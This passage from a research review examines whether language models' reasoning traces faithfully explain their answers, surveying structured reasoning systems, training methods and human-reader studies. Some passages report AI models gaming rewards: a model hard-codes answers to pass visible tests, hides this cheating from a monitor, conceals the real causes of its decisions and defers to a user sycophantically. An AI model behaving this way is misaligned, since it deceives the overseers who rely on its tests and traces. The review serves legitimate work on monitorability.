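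The first version ran for a fixed number of steps. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) added a component that decides when to stop. For multiple-choice questions, it first checks whether the latest inference is enough to answer the question. If it is, the component picks the option closest to that inference, without using the question. If no inference is good enough within the allowed number of steps, the system returns "Unknown". Another component scores partial chains so that the system can pursue several and keep the best.

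This version scored 88.1% on a set of logic puzzles and 78.1% on school science questions. On the puzzles, the component that gave the answer did receive the question, but every statement to prove also appeared in the set with a "not" added. A model that used the question alone could therefore get only 50%, which makes it possible to check whether the chain contributes to the answer.

### Recovering the answer without the question

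The same principle can be used to test traces from an ordinary model. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, gives the steps of a trace to a separate executor that doesn't have the original problem. The executor uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to interpret the steps, along with tools such as a calculator. By Yang's definition, the steps must not reveal intermediate values or the final answer, because an executor could copy them.

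GPT-4o-mini also wrote the traces, for 200 questions from each of six datasets. These are averages over four ways of prompting it:

| Questions | Model's answer correct | Executor's answer correct | Share of the model's correct answers that the executor recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 93.2% | 92.1% | 98.1% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 75.6% | 72.5% | 95.4% |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | 44.9% | 43.5% | 94.9% |
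| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.0% | 61.9% | 85.8% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 67.6% | 49.3% | 68.2% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 24.0% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The maths traces contained nearly everything needed to reach the answer, while the HotpotQA traces usually didn't. On the mixed reasoning tasks, the executor recovered 95.8% of the correct answers from ordinary chain-of-thought but only 45.7% when the prompt told the model to plan first and then solve, even though the model was about equally accurate with both prompts.

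The traces came from standard prompts, so some may have contained the answer despite the rule. The executor's language model may also have filled gaps from memory, and Yang acknowledges that the test is only as reliable as that model.

Recovery shows only that the steps are *sufficient* for the answer, although Yang treats it as a measure of faithfulness. An executor given P1 to P4 from System B would correctly conclude that the claim is payable, even though B decided by loyalty status. To make the answer depend causally on the steps, a developer would have to discard the model's own answer and use the executor's.

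CRAFT, the method that Gajjar and Shah use to train small models for mobile networks, has a weaker recovery test. Its predictor receives the network measurements as well as the trace:

| | What the component receives | When the trace passes |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | $e$ | The answer from $e$ is correct |
| CRAFT | $x$ and $e$ | The answer from $x$ and $e$ together is correct |

CRAFT's predictor might infer the label from the measurements alone or copy it from the trace. A stronger test would withhold the measurements, remove any statement of the label from the trace, and compare the predictor's accuracy with guessing.

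The trained models also receive the measurements when they answer, so their design doesn't force them to use the trace. The best model scored 94.9% at detecting radio interference. A model trained on labels alone scored 18.6% when asked to reason first, but 81% of its outputs contained no readable label. The comparison shows that CRAFT teaches models to reason in the right format and then answer well, but it doesn't show that their answers depend on the reasoning.

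### Carrying uncertainty through the chain

The designs described so far treat each statement in the chain as simply true. Others give statements a strength or a probability, and another component combines these values. Researchers have built and tested two of these designs, argumentative language models and Bonsai, while Glassbox and Scientist AI are proposals.

**Argumentative language models.** Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model write arguments for and against a claim and rate the strength of each from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then gives the verdict. If $v$ is the claim's starting strength, $s$ the combined strength of its supporters and $a$ that of its attackers, one version of the formula is

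$$\begin{cases} v + (1-v)(s-a) & \text{if } s \ge a \\ v - v\,(a-s) & \text{if } s < a \end{cases}$$

The claim P2, that the cause was a crew shortage, starts with a strength of 0.5. A supporting argument based on a log that lists two crew members as missing has a strength of 0.8, and an attacking argument based on a storm that day has a strength of 0.3. Combining them gives P2 a final strength of 0.75, and the system accepts it because it is above 0.5. If the passenger's opponent shows that the log belongs to another flight, and someone lowers the supporting argument's strength to 0.1, P2 falls to 0.4 and the system rejects it. The system was about as accurate as chain-of-thought. The strengths are not probabilities, so 0.75 doesn't mean that 75% of such claims are true.

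*Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2026) uses GPT-4o to split a claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims. For each of the smallest, the system retrieves evidence from documents, images or video, and GPT-4o estimates a likelihood from 0 to 100, adjusting it after each piece of evidence. Combining the likelihoods with the product rule from the previous section worked badly for choosing between answers, because an answer with more sub-claims got a lower score. For questions about television programmes, Sanders and Van Durme averaged the likelihoods instead. They acknowledge that averaging gives too little weight to a very doubtful sub-claim, which is also a weakness of the running average described earlier.

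Bonsai answered 87.7% of science questions and 65.5% of television questions correctly. In another version, GPT-4o read the sub-claims and their scores and picked the answer, which raised accuracy to 95.6% and 68.8%. Sanders and Van Durme accept that this makes the system less transparent. GPT-4o scored 96.0% on a closely related set of science questions without being given any evidence, so it may have recognised the right answer from the sub-claims and relied on memory. The experiment can't rule this out.

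**Glassbox.** Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes using a Bayesian network to do the reasoning. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and tables giving the probabilities. Experts would specify the network in advance. A language model would read each case file and propose values for the variables, the network would compute the probability of the outcome, and another language model would put the result into words.

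The network wouldn't accept the language model's readings as certain. Each would count as evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that reading would be if it were true than if it were false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose the network gives a crew shortage a probability of 0.30 before anyone reads the incident report. The model then reads the report as describing a crew shortage. If that reading is nine times as likely when there was a shortage as when there wasn't, the probability rises to 0.79 rather than 1. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody yet has a sound way to get such ratios from a language model's token probabilities.

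Leonelli illustrates the design with a made-up application for state benefits. The language model first classifies the applicant as unemployed but finds unclear signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict and sends the model back to the bank statements, which resolve it. The final probabilities are 0.91 for unemployment, 0.97 for residency, 0.88 for the contribution record, 0.83 for no income and 0.87 for eligibility. A reader can check these figures against one another. If the law required all four conditions, the probability of eligibility could not exceed 0.83, the lowest of the four. So either some applicants with income still qualify, or the example contains a mistake.

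*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes **Scientist AI**, a system that would explain observations instead of pursuing goals. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The aim is safety, but such a system could also assign a probability to any statement in ordinary language, including each step of an argument. A reader could ask how likely P2 is, and how likely it would be if the log belonged to another flight. But the probabilities would come from a neural network, so readers couldn't follow the calculation as they could in Glassbox.

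### The opacity moves to the premises

Critics can object that these designs only move the opacity to an earlier stage. P2 looks like the simplest line in the airline argument, but someone or something has to produce it from a file of logs, weather reports and emails. If that is a language model, it makes three decisions that readers can't inspect:

- *Choice.* It may pick the log that mentions missing crew over the report that mentions a storm.
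- *Translation.* It turns "two of the crew were stuck in Oslo by snow" into either `cause = "crew shortage"` or `cause = "storm"`.
- *Probability.* It gives P2 a figure such as 0.90.

The loyalty status could affect any of these. System B could write "crew shortage" for members and "storm" for everyone else, and a flawless solver would approve the members' claims and refuse the rest. Every answer would follow from the program, but the decisions would be as biased as before.

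Creswell and colleagues discuss a simple example in which the question is what colour Greg the lion is, and the facts mention one white lion and one green lion. The answer depends on which lion the selection module picks. The trace shows which lion the module picked, but not why.

Bonsai's published example shows that a reader may learn little from a visible probability. Bonsai scores the claim that the Webb space telescope's primary camera will capture the first photons. The score starts at 30% because an Ariane 6 rocket is visible, rises to 70% because the telescope appears in its deployed form, and reaches 80% because the telescope's name is on the rocket. These observations suggest that the video is about the telescope, but none of them concerns the camera. The first observation is also probably wrong, because Webb flew on an Ariane 5.

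More systematic evidence comes from *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning models that write programs for a solver. The models worked on scheduling, planning and logic puzzles, with instructions to leave the solving to the program. Another language model labelled 2,000 traces and the programs that followed them.

In 85% of the traces, the model had started solving the problem itself, and in 77% it had reached a complete answer before it wrote the program. Most programs then computed the answer afresh. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the trace:

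| How the program used the trace's answer | Programs | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printed it without computing anything | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Computed an answer with some decisions already fixed | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searched in an order that led to it | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Computed the answer independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

When the trace's answer was right, all four kinds of program were correct at least 93% of the time, so nobody could tell them apart by checking their outputs. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of the 47 programs that copied the answer and computed nothing, all for the same planning task. One advantage of these puzzles over the airline case is that their facts need no interpretation.

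### What the designers can reply

One approach is to hide more of the input from the model. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places in two sets of scheduling problems with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T3", and supplied the real values only when the program ran. Models then wrote 97% less text in which they solved the problem themselves, with no loss of accuracy. Warnings in the prompt had reduced such text by only about a quarter across all the tasks.

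An airline could do the same by having a model read only the policy and write a general program, which would then receive the facts of each claim. The model could not tailor the rule to a passenger it knew nothing about. If the program used loyalty status, that would appear in the code. This protects P3 and P4, which come from the policy, but not P2, because something still has to read the incident report and fill in the cause.

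A second reply is that the remaining opacity is easier to deal with. Lyu and colleagues accept that their translation stage is opaque, but the reader knows that the answer depends on the statements it produces. A passenger who proves that P2 is false has therefore refuted the basis of the decision. With an ordinary trace, the system might have reached the same decision without relying on P2. Leonelli makes a similar point about benefits claims, where an applicant could challenge a single variable, such as the contribution record.

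The design also makes bias easier to test for. A deterministic solver must give the same answer to two claims with the same program and facts. An airline could submit pairs of claims that differ only in loyalty status and compare the premises. If the premises never differ, loyalty status has had no effect on those decisions. I think being able to run this test is the best reason to build such systems, even though it doesn't show how the model chose P2.

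Leonelli's third reply is that a network can flag doubtful reports from the language model, as it did with the applicant's income. This works only if the mistake conflicts with something else in the network. Leonelli concedes that a model might systematically miss the wording that signals a condition, and that the network's structure wouldn't reveal this. A badly specified network would still produce an orderly trace, which officials might trust more than a chatbot's plain answer.

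### Costs in accuracy and range

Restricting the last stage can raise accuracy. It did so for the weaker models of 2022 and 2023, which often made mistakes when they carried out several steps at once. Current reasoning models gain less. In the study by Amonkar and colleagues, the complete answers in the traces were wrong only 2% to 13% of the time, depending on the model, so the solver mainly adds a guarantee. About a tenth of the programs produced no output, mostly because one model called solver functions that don't exist.

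Taking the answer only from the written chain lowers accuracy more when the chain leaves things out. If Yang's executor had given the final answers, accuracy on the mixed reasoning tasks would have fallen from 67.6% to 49.3%. Bonsai scored about eight percentage points lower on science questions with a formula than with the judge.

These designs also cover fewer tasks. A solver works only on problems that can be stated formally. Selection-Inference assumes that the question has a definite answer and that the listed facts are enough to reach it. A Glassbox network for delayed flights would not work for lost luggage, so experts would have to build another. None of the tested systems handles the open-ended requests people make of a chatbot, such as asking whether to accept the airline's offer.

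### Making the computation itself easier to read

All these designs still include a neural network whose calculations are hard to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI try to make the network itself simpler. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing almost all the connection weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. Then, for each of a set of simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't need.

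One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the part of the model that remained, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The researchers could trace the whole process. Parts like this were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

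This explains how a model picks one token, not whether a longer argument supports its answer. In principle, it could show how a translation stage arrives at `cause = "crew shortage"`. But sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and matching quotation marks is much simpler than interpreting an incident report.

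## Can training make a model's own reasoning more explainable?

Developers can train a model to write better explanations rather than control what each component receives. Most published recipes for reasoning models instead reward correct final answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that this favours traces that help a model reach those answers, even if the traces aren't valid derivations. Such training sometimes makes traces more informative anyway, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that the effect depends strongly on the training data.

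No program can directly compute whether a reasoning trace explains an answer, so developers who want more explainable reasoning have to reward something measurable instead. A model may improve on that measure without its traces explaining its answers any better.

### Text that is easy to check

An early approach was to reward models for writing text that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two language models against each other on school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated as correct. These solutions had to be correct when the prover played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

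As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Training for correctness alone gave higher accuracy, but people found the solutions harder to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it was about 20 percentage points (60% instead of 80%).

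Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by first training a solver for accuracy only, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The combined system scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the original game scored 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

The translator's text is a post-hoc justification, because the solver has already answered. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer, which is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility means being able to verify a solution, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". This kind of legibility is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a maths answer is right.

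### Facts, a plan and a confidence score

*ReFIne* aims at clear structure, faithfulness and calibrated confidence together. Its models write six sections in a fixed order:

1. *Understanding* restates the problem.
2. *Facts* lists the quantities and conditions the model will use.
3. *Plan* outlines the steps.
4. *Reasoning* carries them out, referring back to the first three sections by name.
5. *Final answer* gives the result and a brief justification.
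6. *Self-assessment* comments on how sound the reasoning is and gives a confidence score from 0 to 10.

For an airline claim, the facts would include the arrival time and the cause of the delay, and a step in the reasoning might be, "From the facts, the flight was four hours late."

Training has two stages. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote the sections one after another for 10,000 maths problems. It did not have the correct answers, so it did not write the traces backward from them. The researchers discarded about 2,000 traces with wrong answers. Because this left mostly high confidence scores, they adjusted the scores to include more low ones. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate the traces.

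The second stage used 2,000 problems, 1,400 of which Qwen3-8B had previously got wrong. Each model made four attempts at every problem, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score gives equal weight to four parts:

- *Correctness:* 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- *Structure:* 1 if every section appears exactly once and in order, and otherwise 0.
- *References:* one third each if the reasoning section contains the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan".
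- *Confidence:* $1 - (p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated score divided by 10 and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Leaving out the score costs a full point.

With a stated confidence of 8 out of 10, the confidence part is worth 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time on such problems, it earns 0.84 on average. Always stating 10 would earn 0.80, and always stating 5 would earn 0.75, so an accurate figure pays best. (The formula is one minus the Brier score described earlier.)

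A model could also earn the full confidence reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0, but the correctness reward makes this a bad strategy. If $q$ is the chance that its best attempt is right, making that attempt and stating $q$ earns an average of $1 + q^2$ from the two rewards before weighting, while deliberately answering wrongly earns 1.

For comparison, the researchers trained "Plain" models of the same sizes on the same amount of data, but with ordinary traces and a second stage that rewarded only correct answers. ReFIne models produced the right sections in the right order in more than 99.7% of their traces. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter ReFIne model had an expected calibration error of 3.2%, compared with 10.5% for its Plain counterpart.

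ReFIne models also did better on a version of the hint test in which a "professor" gives the correct answer. The test counts only problems that a model got wrong without the hint and right with it. These are averages over four sets of questions, with the original Qwen3 models included:

| Parameters | ReFIne mentions the hint | Plain mentions it | Original Qwen3 mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 79% | 65% | 81% |
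| 4 billion | 94% | 66% | 75% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 79% | 73% |

The smallest ReFIne model beat its Plain counterpart but not the model it was trained from. The two larger models each beat both of theirs. The ReFIne models were about as accurate as the Plain models on most of the main tests, but 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate on three harder sets of competition problems.

### What ReFIne's rewards measure

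The reference reward only checks for three words. A model could earn the full reward by writing, "I will ignore the facts, the plan and my understanding." The trained models did not do this. Claude Opus judged that 92% to 98% of their references used material from the section they named. But these references are weaker than premise links, because "from the facts" doesn't identify which fact the step relies on, and the reward doesn't check whether that fact is enough to support the step.

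*ReFIne* attributes the better hint disclosure partly to the facts section, where a model lists everything it has been told. Listing everything could lead the model to mention hints that had no effect on its answer. ReFIne models were 1.28 times as likely as Plain models to mention the hint across all problems, and the averages in the table give a ratio of 1.27 for problems where the hint changed the answer. Because these ratios are so close, ReFIne models may simply mention hints more often, without being better at recognising which ones mattered.

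How much more readable the traces are depends on the judge:

| Judge | Models compared | Preferred ReFIne | Preferred Plain | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1.7 billion | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 1.7 billion | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Paid human workers | 8 billion | 52% | 47% | 1% |

All three favoured ReFIne, but the human study had at most 240 judgements, so a six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

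The confidence reward has a different gap. The paper defines reliability as judging whether *each step* is rigorous and then estimating the chance that the answer is right, but the reward scores only the estimate. If two errors in a trace cancel out and the answer is correct, a confidence of 10 earns the full reward. The researchers also randomly replaced words and numbers in finished traces, kept the answers, and asked for new confidence scores. On MATH-500, the largest model's average fell only from 9.75 to 9.48 out of 10. The score depends on what the trace contains, but a model that assessed each step should have lowered its confidence much more when the trace was badly damaged.

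It isn't clear that the confidence reward improved calibration. The smallest model was better calibrated on three of the four sets of questions when trained without the reward than with the full method. On AIME 2024, its expected calibration error was 11.6% without the reward and 30.5% with the full method, and three repeat runs of the full method gave errors between 20% and 41%. The paper describes calibration as worse without the reward, but its figures show this only for MATH-500. The comparison isn't conclusive because it included only one training run without the reward. ReFIne's calibration advantage over the Plain models may come mainly from the first stage of training, since the Plain models never learned to give a confidence score.

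To test whether the rest of a response causally depended on its first three sections, the researchers took problems the models had solved, multiplied every number in those sections by a random factor between 2 and 5, and had the models write the rest again. Accuracy fell by 27 to 50 percentage points for the smallest model, depending on the questions, but by only 4 to 19 points for the largest, which often went back to the original problem and detected the discrepancy. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because a model that solves a hard problem once may fail on a second attempt. Rerunning the models with the numbers unchanged would show how much.

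Rewarding reasoning for looking good can make a model's written reasoning diverge from its computation. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes how a model trained not to write problematic reasoning can learn to hide that reasoning while keeping the behaviour behind it.

### Traces that predict other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace for helping someone predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. Suppose a model approves a claim from a loyalty member. Another language model, the simulator, reads the claim, the trace and the decision, then predicts what the first model would decide if the claim didn't mention the membership. The trace gets credit if the prediction is right:

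$$F = \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\,\big]$$

Here $x_o$, $r_o$ and $y_o$ are the original question, trace and answer. $x_c$ is the altered question, $y_c$ is the model's actual answer to it, and $g$ is the simulator. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Citing the membership as the deciding factor in a trace helps the simulator if the membership did decide the claim, but would mislead it if the membership made no difference. Unlike ReFIne's reward, this one therefore discourages indiscriminate mentions. *Position* (2026) describes tests of this kind as checks of self-consistency, because the behaviour a trace implies should match what the model does.

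When a trace fails the test, the model rewrites it to state directly that the cue influenced the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, training with rewriting took two hours to reach a score that took more than ten hours with reinforcement learning alone.

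Most experiments used 1,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions, each with two options. The researchers trained on six kinds of cue and kept six others for testing. They scored the results with a combination of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false alarms})}$$

Recall is the share of influential cues that the simulator detects, and a false alarm is a harmless cue that it treats as influential. A model whose traces never mention a cue would score about 0 because recall would be 0. A model that always attributed its answer to the cue would also score 0, because every harmless cue would cause a false alarm.

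For GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator given only the answers didn't improve, so the traces themselves had become more informative. Training also beat the best prompts, by 25 points for Qwen3-235B, even though one of those prompts explained the test to the model. Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

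In one example, a user asks whether a woman was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and gives the view that she wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed, and its trace never attributed this to the user's view. After training, the model first argued in its trace that she was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It gave the same answer as before, but the trace now showed that it was deferring to the user.

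The method failed or fell short in three places:

- *Cues that argue against an option.* A label such as "INCORRECT answer" also influenced Qwen3-235B, but training raised its score on these cues only from 53% to 57%. On cues in favour of an option, the score rose from 34% to 72%.
- *More general changes.* Another version used related questions, for instance with "most" changed to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four sets, the model's answers had become easier to predict, but its traces hadn't become more helpful.
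- *Transfer.* Training on cues didn't help with the related questions, or the other way round.

So the method makes traces more complete about the kinds of influence it trains on, but it doesn't show that the rest of a trace affects the answer. A model might correctly predict that it will follow the user's opinion, then fill the trace with arguments that have no effect on the answer. The training examples could encourage this, because the model already knows the answer when it rewrites its failed traces.

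### Traces that carry information about the output

A proposal from October 2026 needs neither a judge nor planted cues. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace according to how much it reveals about the output that follows, beyond what the question already reveals. This quantity is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(O;E \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(o \mid x, e)}{p(o \mid x)}\right]$$

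where $x$ is the question, $e$ the trace and $o$ the output. It is zero if the model would give the same outputs with the same probabilities whatever trace it had written.

To estimate it, the model writes $n$ traces and outputs for the same question. The reward for trace $i$ compares the probability of its output under that trace with the average probability of the same output under all $n$ traces:

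$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, e_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, e_k)\right)\right]$$

Dividing by $|o_i|$, the number of tokens in the output, keeps long outputs from dominating. Suppose an airline model writes four traces, and the one-token output "payable" has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or 1.10. If the probability were 0.9 after every trace, the reward would be zero.

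Two additions guard against side effects. The method caps the reward of the most informative quarter of traces, so training concentrates on the others. It also limits how far the probabilities of outputs *given a trace* can move from those of the original model. Without that limit, the model could raise its reward by using a private code in which, say, "therefore" means "payable".

Anwar and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each output followed the conclusion or plan in its trace. They also measured causal influence by cutting traces short at several points and recording how much the probability of a given outcome changed.

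| Task | Agreement between trace and output | Causal influence of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Rose from 6.8% to 78.6% | 6.1 times as high |
| Answering customers about faulty products | Rose from 70.5% to 100% | 2.8 times as high |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Rose by 9.3 points | No improvement |
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Rose by 6.5 points | No improvement |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | No change | No improvement |

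The large gains came from models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made misleading. The programming model, for example, had learned to pass the visible tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor. Its traces often described a general method when its programs just contained the answers to those tests. After the new training, the share of programs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%. Agreement between traces and programs improved partly because the model started writing the honest programs its traces described, and partly because its traces became more open about cheating.

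Results were much weaker for a model without such damage. On graduate-level science questions, 45.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces had at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, up from 41.9%. A difference that small could be due to chance.

### Why informative traces can still fall short

The reward compares the same output under different traces, so a high reward shows that the output depends on something in the trace, but not necessarily on the reasoning. For example, a trace could begin with "payable" and continue with three paragraphs of argument. The output would then follow the first word regardless of the argument.

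On 50 science questions, Anwar and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace with its final answer alone. The answers scored 102.7 on their scale, slightly more than the full reasoning's 100.1, so the reward barely distinguishes between reasoning that leads to an answer and a statement of the answer. Their trained models don't seem to have relied on stating the answer, though. When the researchers removed copied answers from the programming model's traces, the share of cheats the monitor caught fell only from 37.4% to 35.6%.

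A related gap appeared in the tests with harmful requests, where the traces became better guides to the response but the decision to help or refuse depended on them no more than before. A trace can reveal a lot about the wording of a response without affecting that decision.

The reward also doesn't encourage completeness. It measures only information that the question doesn't already provide, and an airline passenger's loyalty status is part of the question. If the status alone decides the claim, the output is equally probable after every trace, so the reward is zero whether or not a trace mentions the status. The reward therefore doesn't train the model to disclose it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that this kind of information is necessary but not sufficient for detecting a model's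 behaviour from its traces.

Rewarding causal dependence directly can also fail. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes rewarding models for how much their behaviour changed when someone disturbed their reasoning. This improved neither faithfulness nor the dependence it was meant to increase. The paper suggests that a model can earn such a reward by depending on the *presence* of a reasoning section, whatever the section says. A better reward would compare the real reasoning with filler of the same length. The paper also found that results varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between different rewards, so comparing these methods requires several training runs of each.

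### Coverage of the four requirements

| Method | Causal dependence | Completeness | Premise links | Step confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier games | Not tested | Not tested | Easier to check, but premises not named | Not tested |
| ReFIne | Partly tested, with no comparison to Plain models | More hints mentioned, perhaps including irrelevant ones | Names sections, not individual premises | Not tested; covers only the final answer |
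| Counterfactual Simulation Training | Not tested | Large gains for persuasive cues, small or none for other influences | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mutual-information reward | Large gains in two damaged models, none on harmful requests | Not tested for influences in the question | Not tested | Not tested |

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* proposes a more direct way to train premise links. It trains the model only on traces with correct answers, and adds a penalty when a step depends on earlier text other than the steps that support it. In the airline case, this would discourage a model from taking the length of the delay from a form field while citing a calculation. The penalty targets the mismatch between logical support and causal influence discussed earlier, but it can only be as accurate as the graph of which steps support which.

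The empty column for step confidence reflects the difficulty of labelling individual steps. ReFIne's confidence formula would work equally well for steps, with $y$ showing whether a step was right. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, but someone would have to label each step or trust a checker to do it. A model trained against a checker that wrongly accepted P3 would learn to be confident in P3.

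## Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Even if a trace did explain its answer, readers could misunderstand it. A reader might correctly see that P1 to P4 support "payable" but be wrong about which of them led the model to write it. Researchers have tested both people and language models, and found that both are much better at judging whether steps support an answer than at identifying which steps led the model to it.

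### Which sentence caused the next one?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school maths problems. For a given target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again. The model always chose its most probable token, so any change came from the deletion, not chance. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

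They then gave 80 people, all with university degrees, 50 questions each. Every question showed a trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose removal would change the target. A hint showed how the changed target would begin. The best scorers earned a bonus.

On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning traces made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question did no better on it.

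On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. These majority choices were right 40% of the time according to the paper's main text. The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible because it would mean 10.5 correct answers. Across all 50 questions, the most popular choice was also right 40% of the time. That is low, but probably too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck, so a group of readers may notice something that most individuals miss.

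The average also combines very different scores for the models. Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9%, worse than guessing, on traces from Qwen3-32B. The statistical test accounted for differences between participants but not between questions, so the gap may come from the particular questions rather than the models.

### What deleting a sentence measures

One question used a trace about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options were:

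- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a suggestion to understand the components first

The correct answer is C, though B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the same fact as the target sentence. The model could still get the length of a sprint from the original problem without B, but without C it started a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find".

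One objection is that this measures sensitivity to wording rather than reliance on a reason. Deleting C changed what the model wrote next, but nothing suggests it changed the sprint distance the model assumed. The model might have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later. Always choosing the most probable token makes this problem worse, because a tiny shift in probability can replace a sentence with one that was almost as likely.

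A question about sheep supports the objection. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and the target sentence calculates Charleston's total as 4 times 20. Readers most often chose the line saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep. The calculation uses this premise, but it counted as a wrong answer. Deleting the line had no effect, probably because the trace repeats the same fact just before the target.

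In another example, a model worked out the price of 16 glasses and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see", the model went straight to stating the total instead. Whether a model stops to check its work can matter a great deal, and few readers would guess that it depended on those words. The most common choice was a line that calculated the discounted price of a glass.

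So people are bad at predicting which sentences influence later ones. The study didn't measure effects on the final answer, so it doesn't show that people misjudge the reasons for that answer. Causal dependence concerns changes to what a step asserts, and a sentence like "let me break this down" asserts almost nothing that could be changed.

### Turning points in a trace

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did measure effects on the final answer. They used resampling, a causal test described earlier, at every step of a trace. A step's importance is how much it changes the probability that the model reaches the trace's final answer. They estimated each probability from only 50 continuations, so comparing two neighbouring points can miss changes of less than about 28 percentage points. To address this, they pooled neighbouring steps and looked for lasting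 jumps. They called a step "consequential" if there was at least a 95% chance that it had changed that probability by more than 10 points. In responses from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

Two self-checks from a geometry problem show how hard such steps are to recognise. One was about a possible error in the problem setup, and it had no effect on the probability of reaching the final answer. The other was about whether the model had given point A the wrong coordinates. It led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

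This measure finds turning points, which are not always the steps an answer relies on. As in the earlier example of resampling P1, a step that the model would have written anyway scores zero, even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can score zero, but argue that this is useful information because the step did not change where the model was heading.

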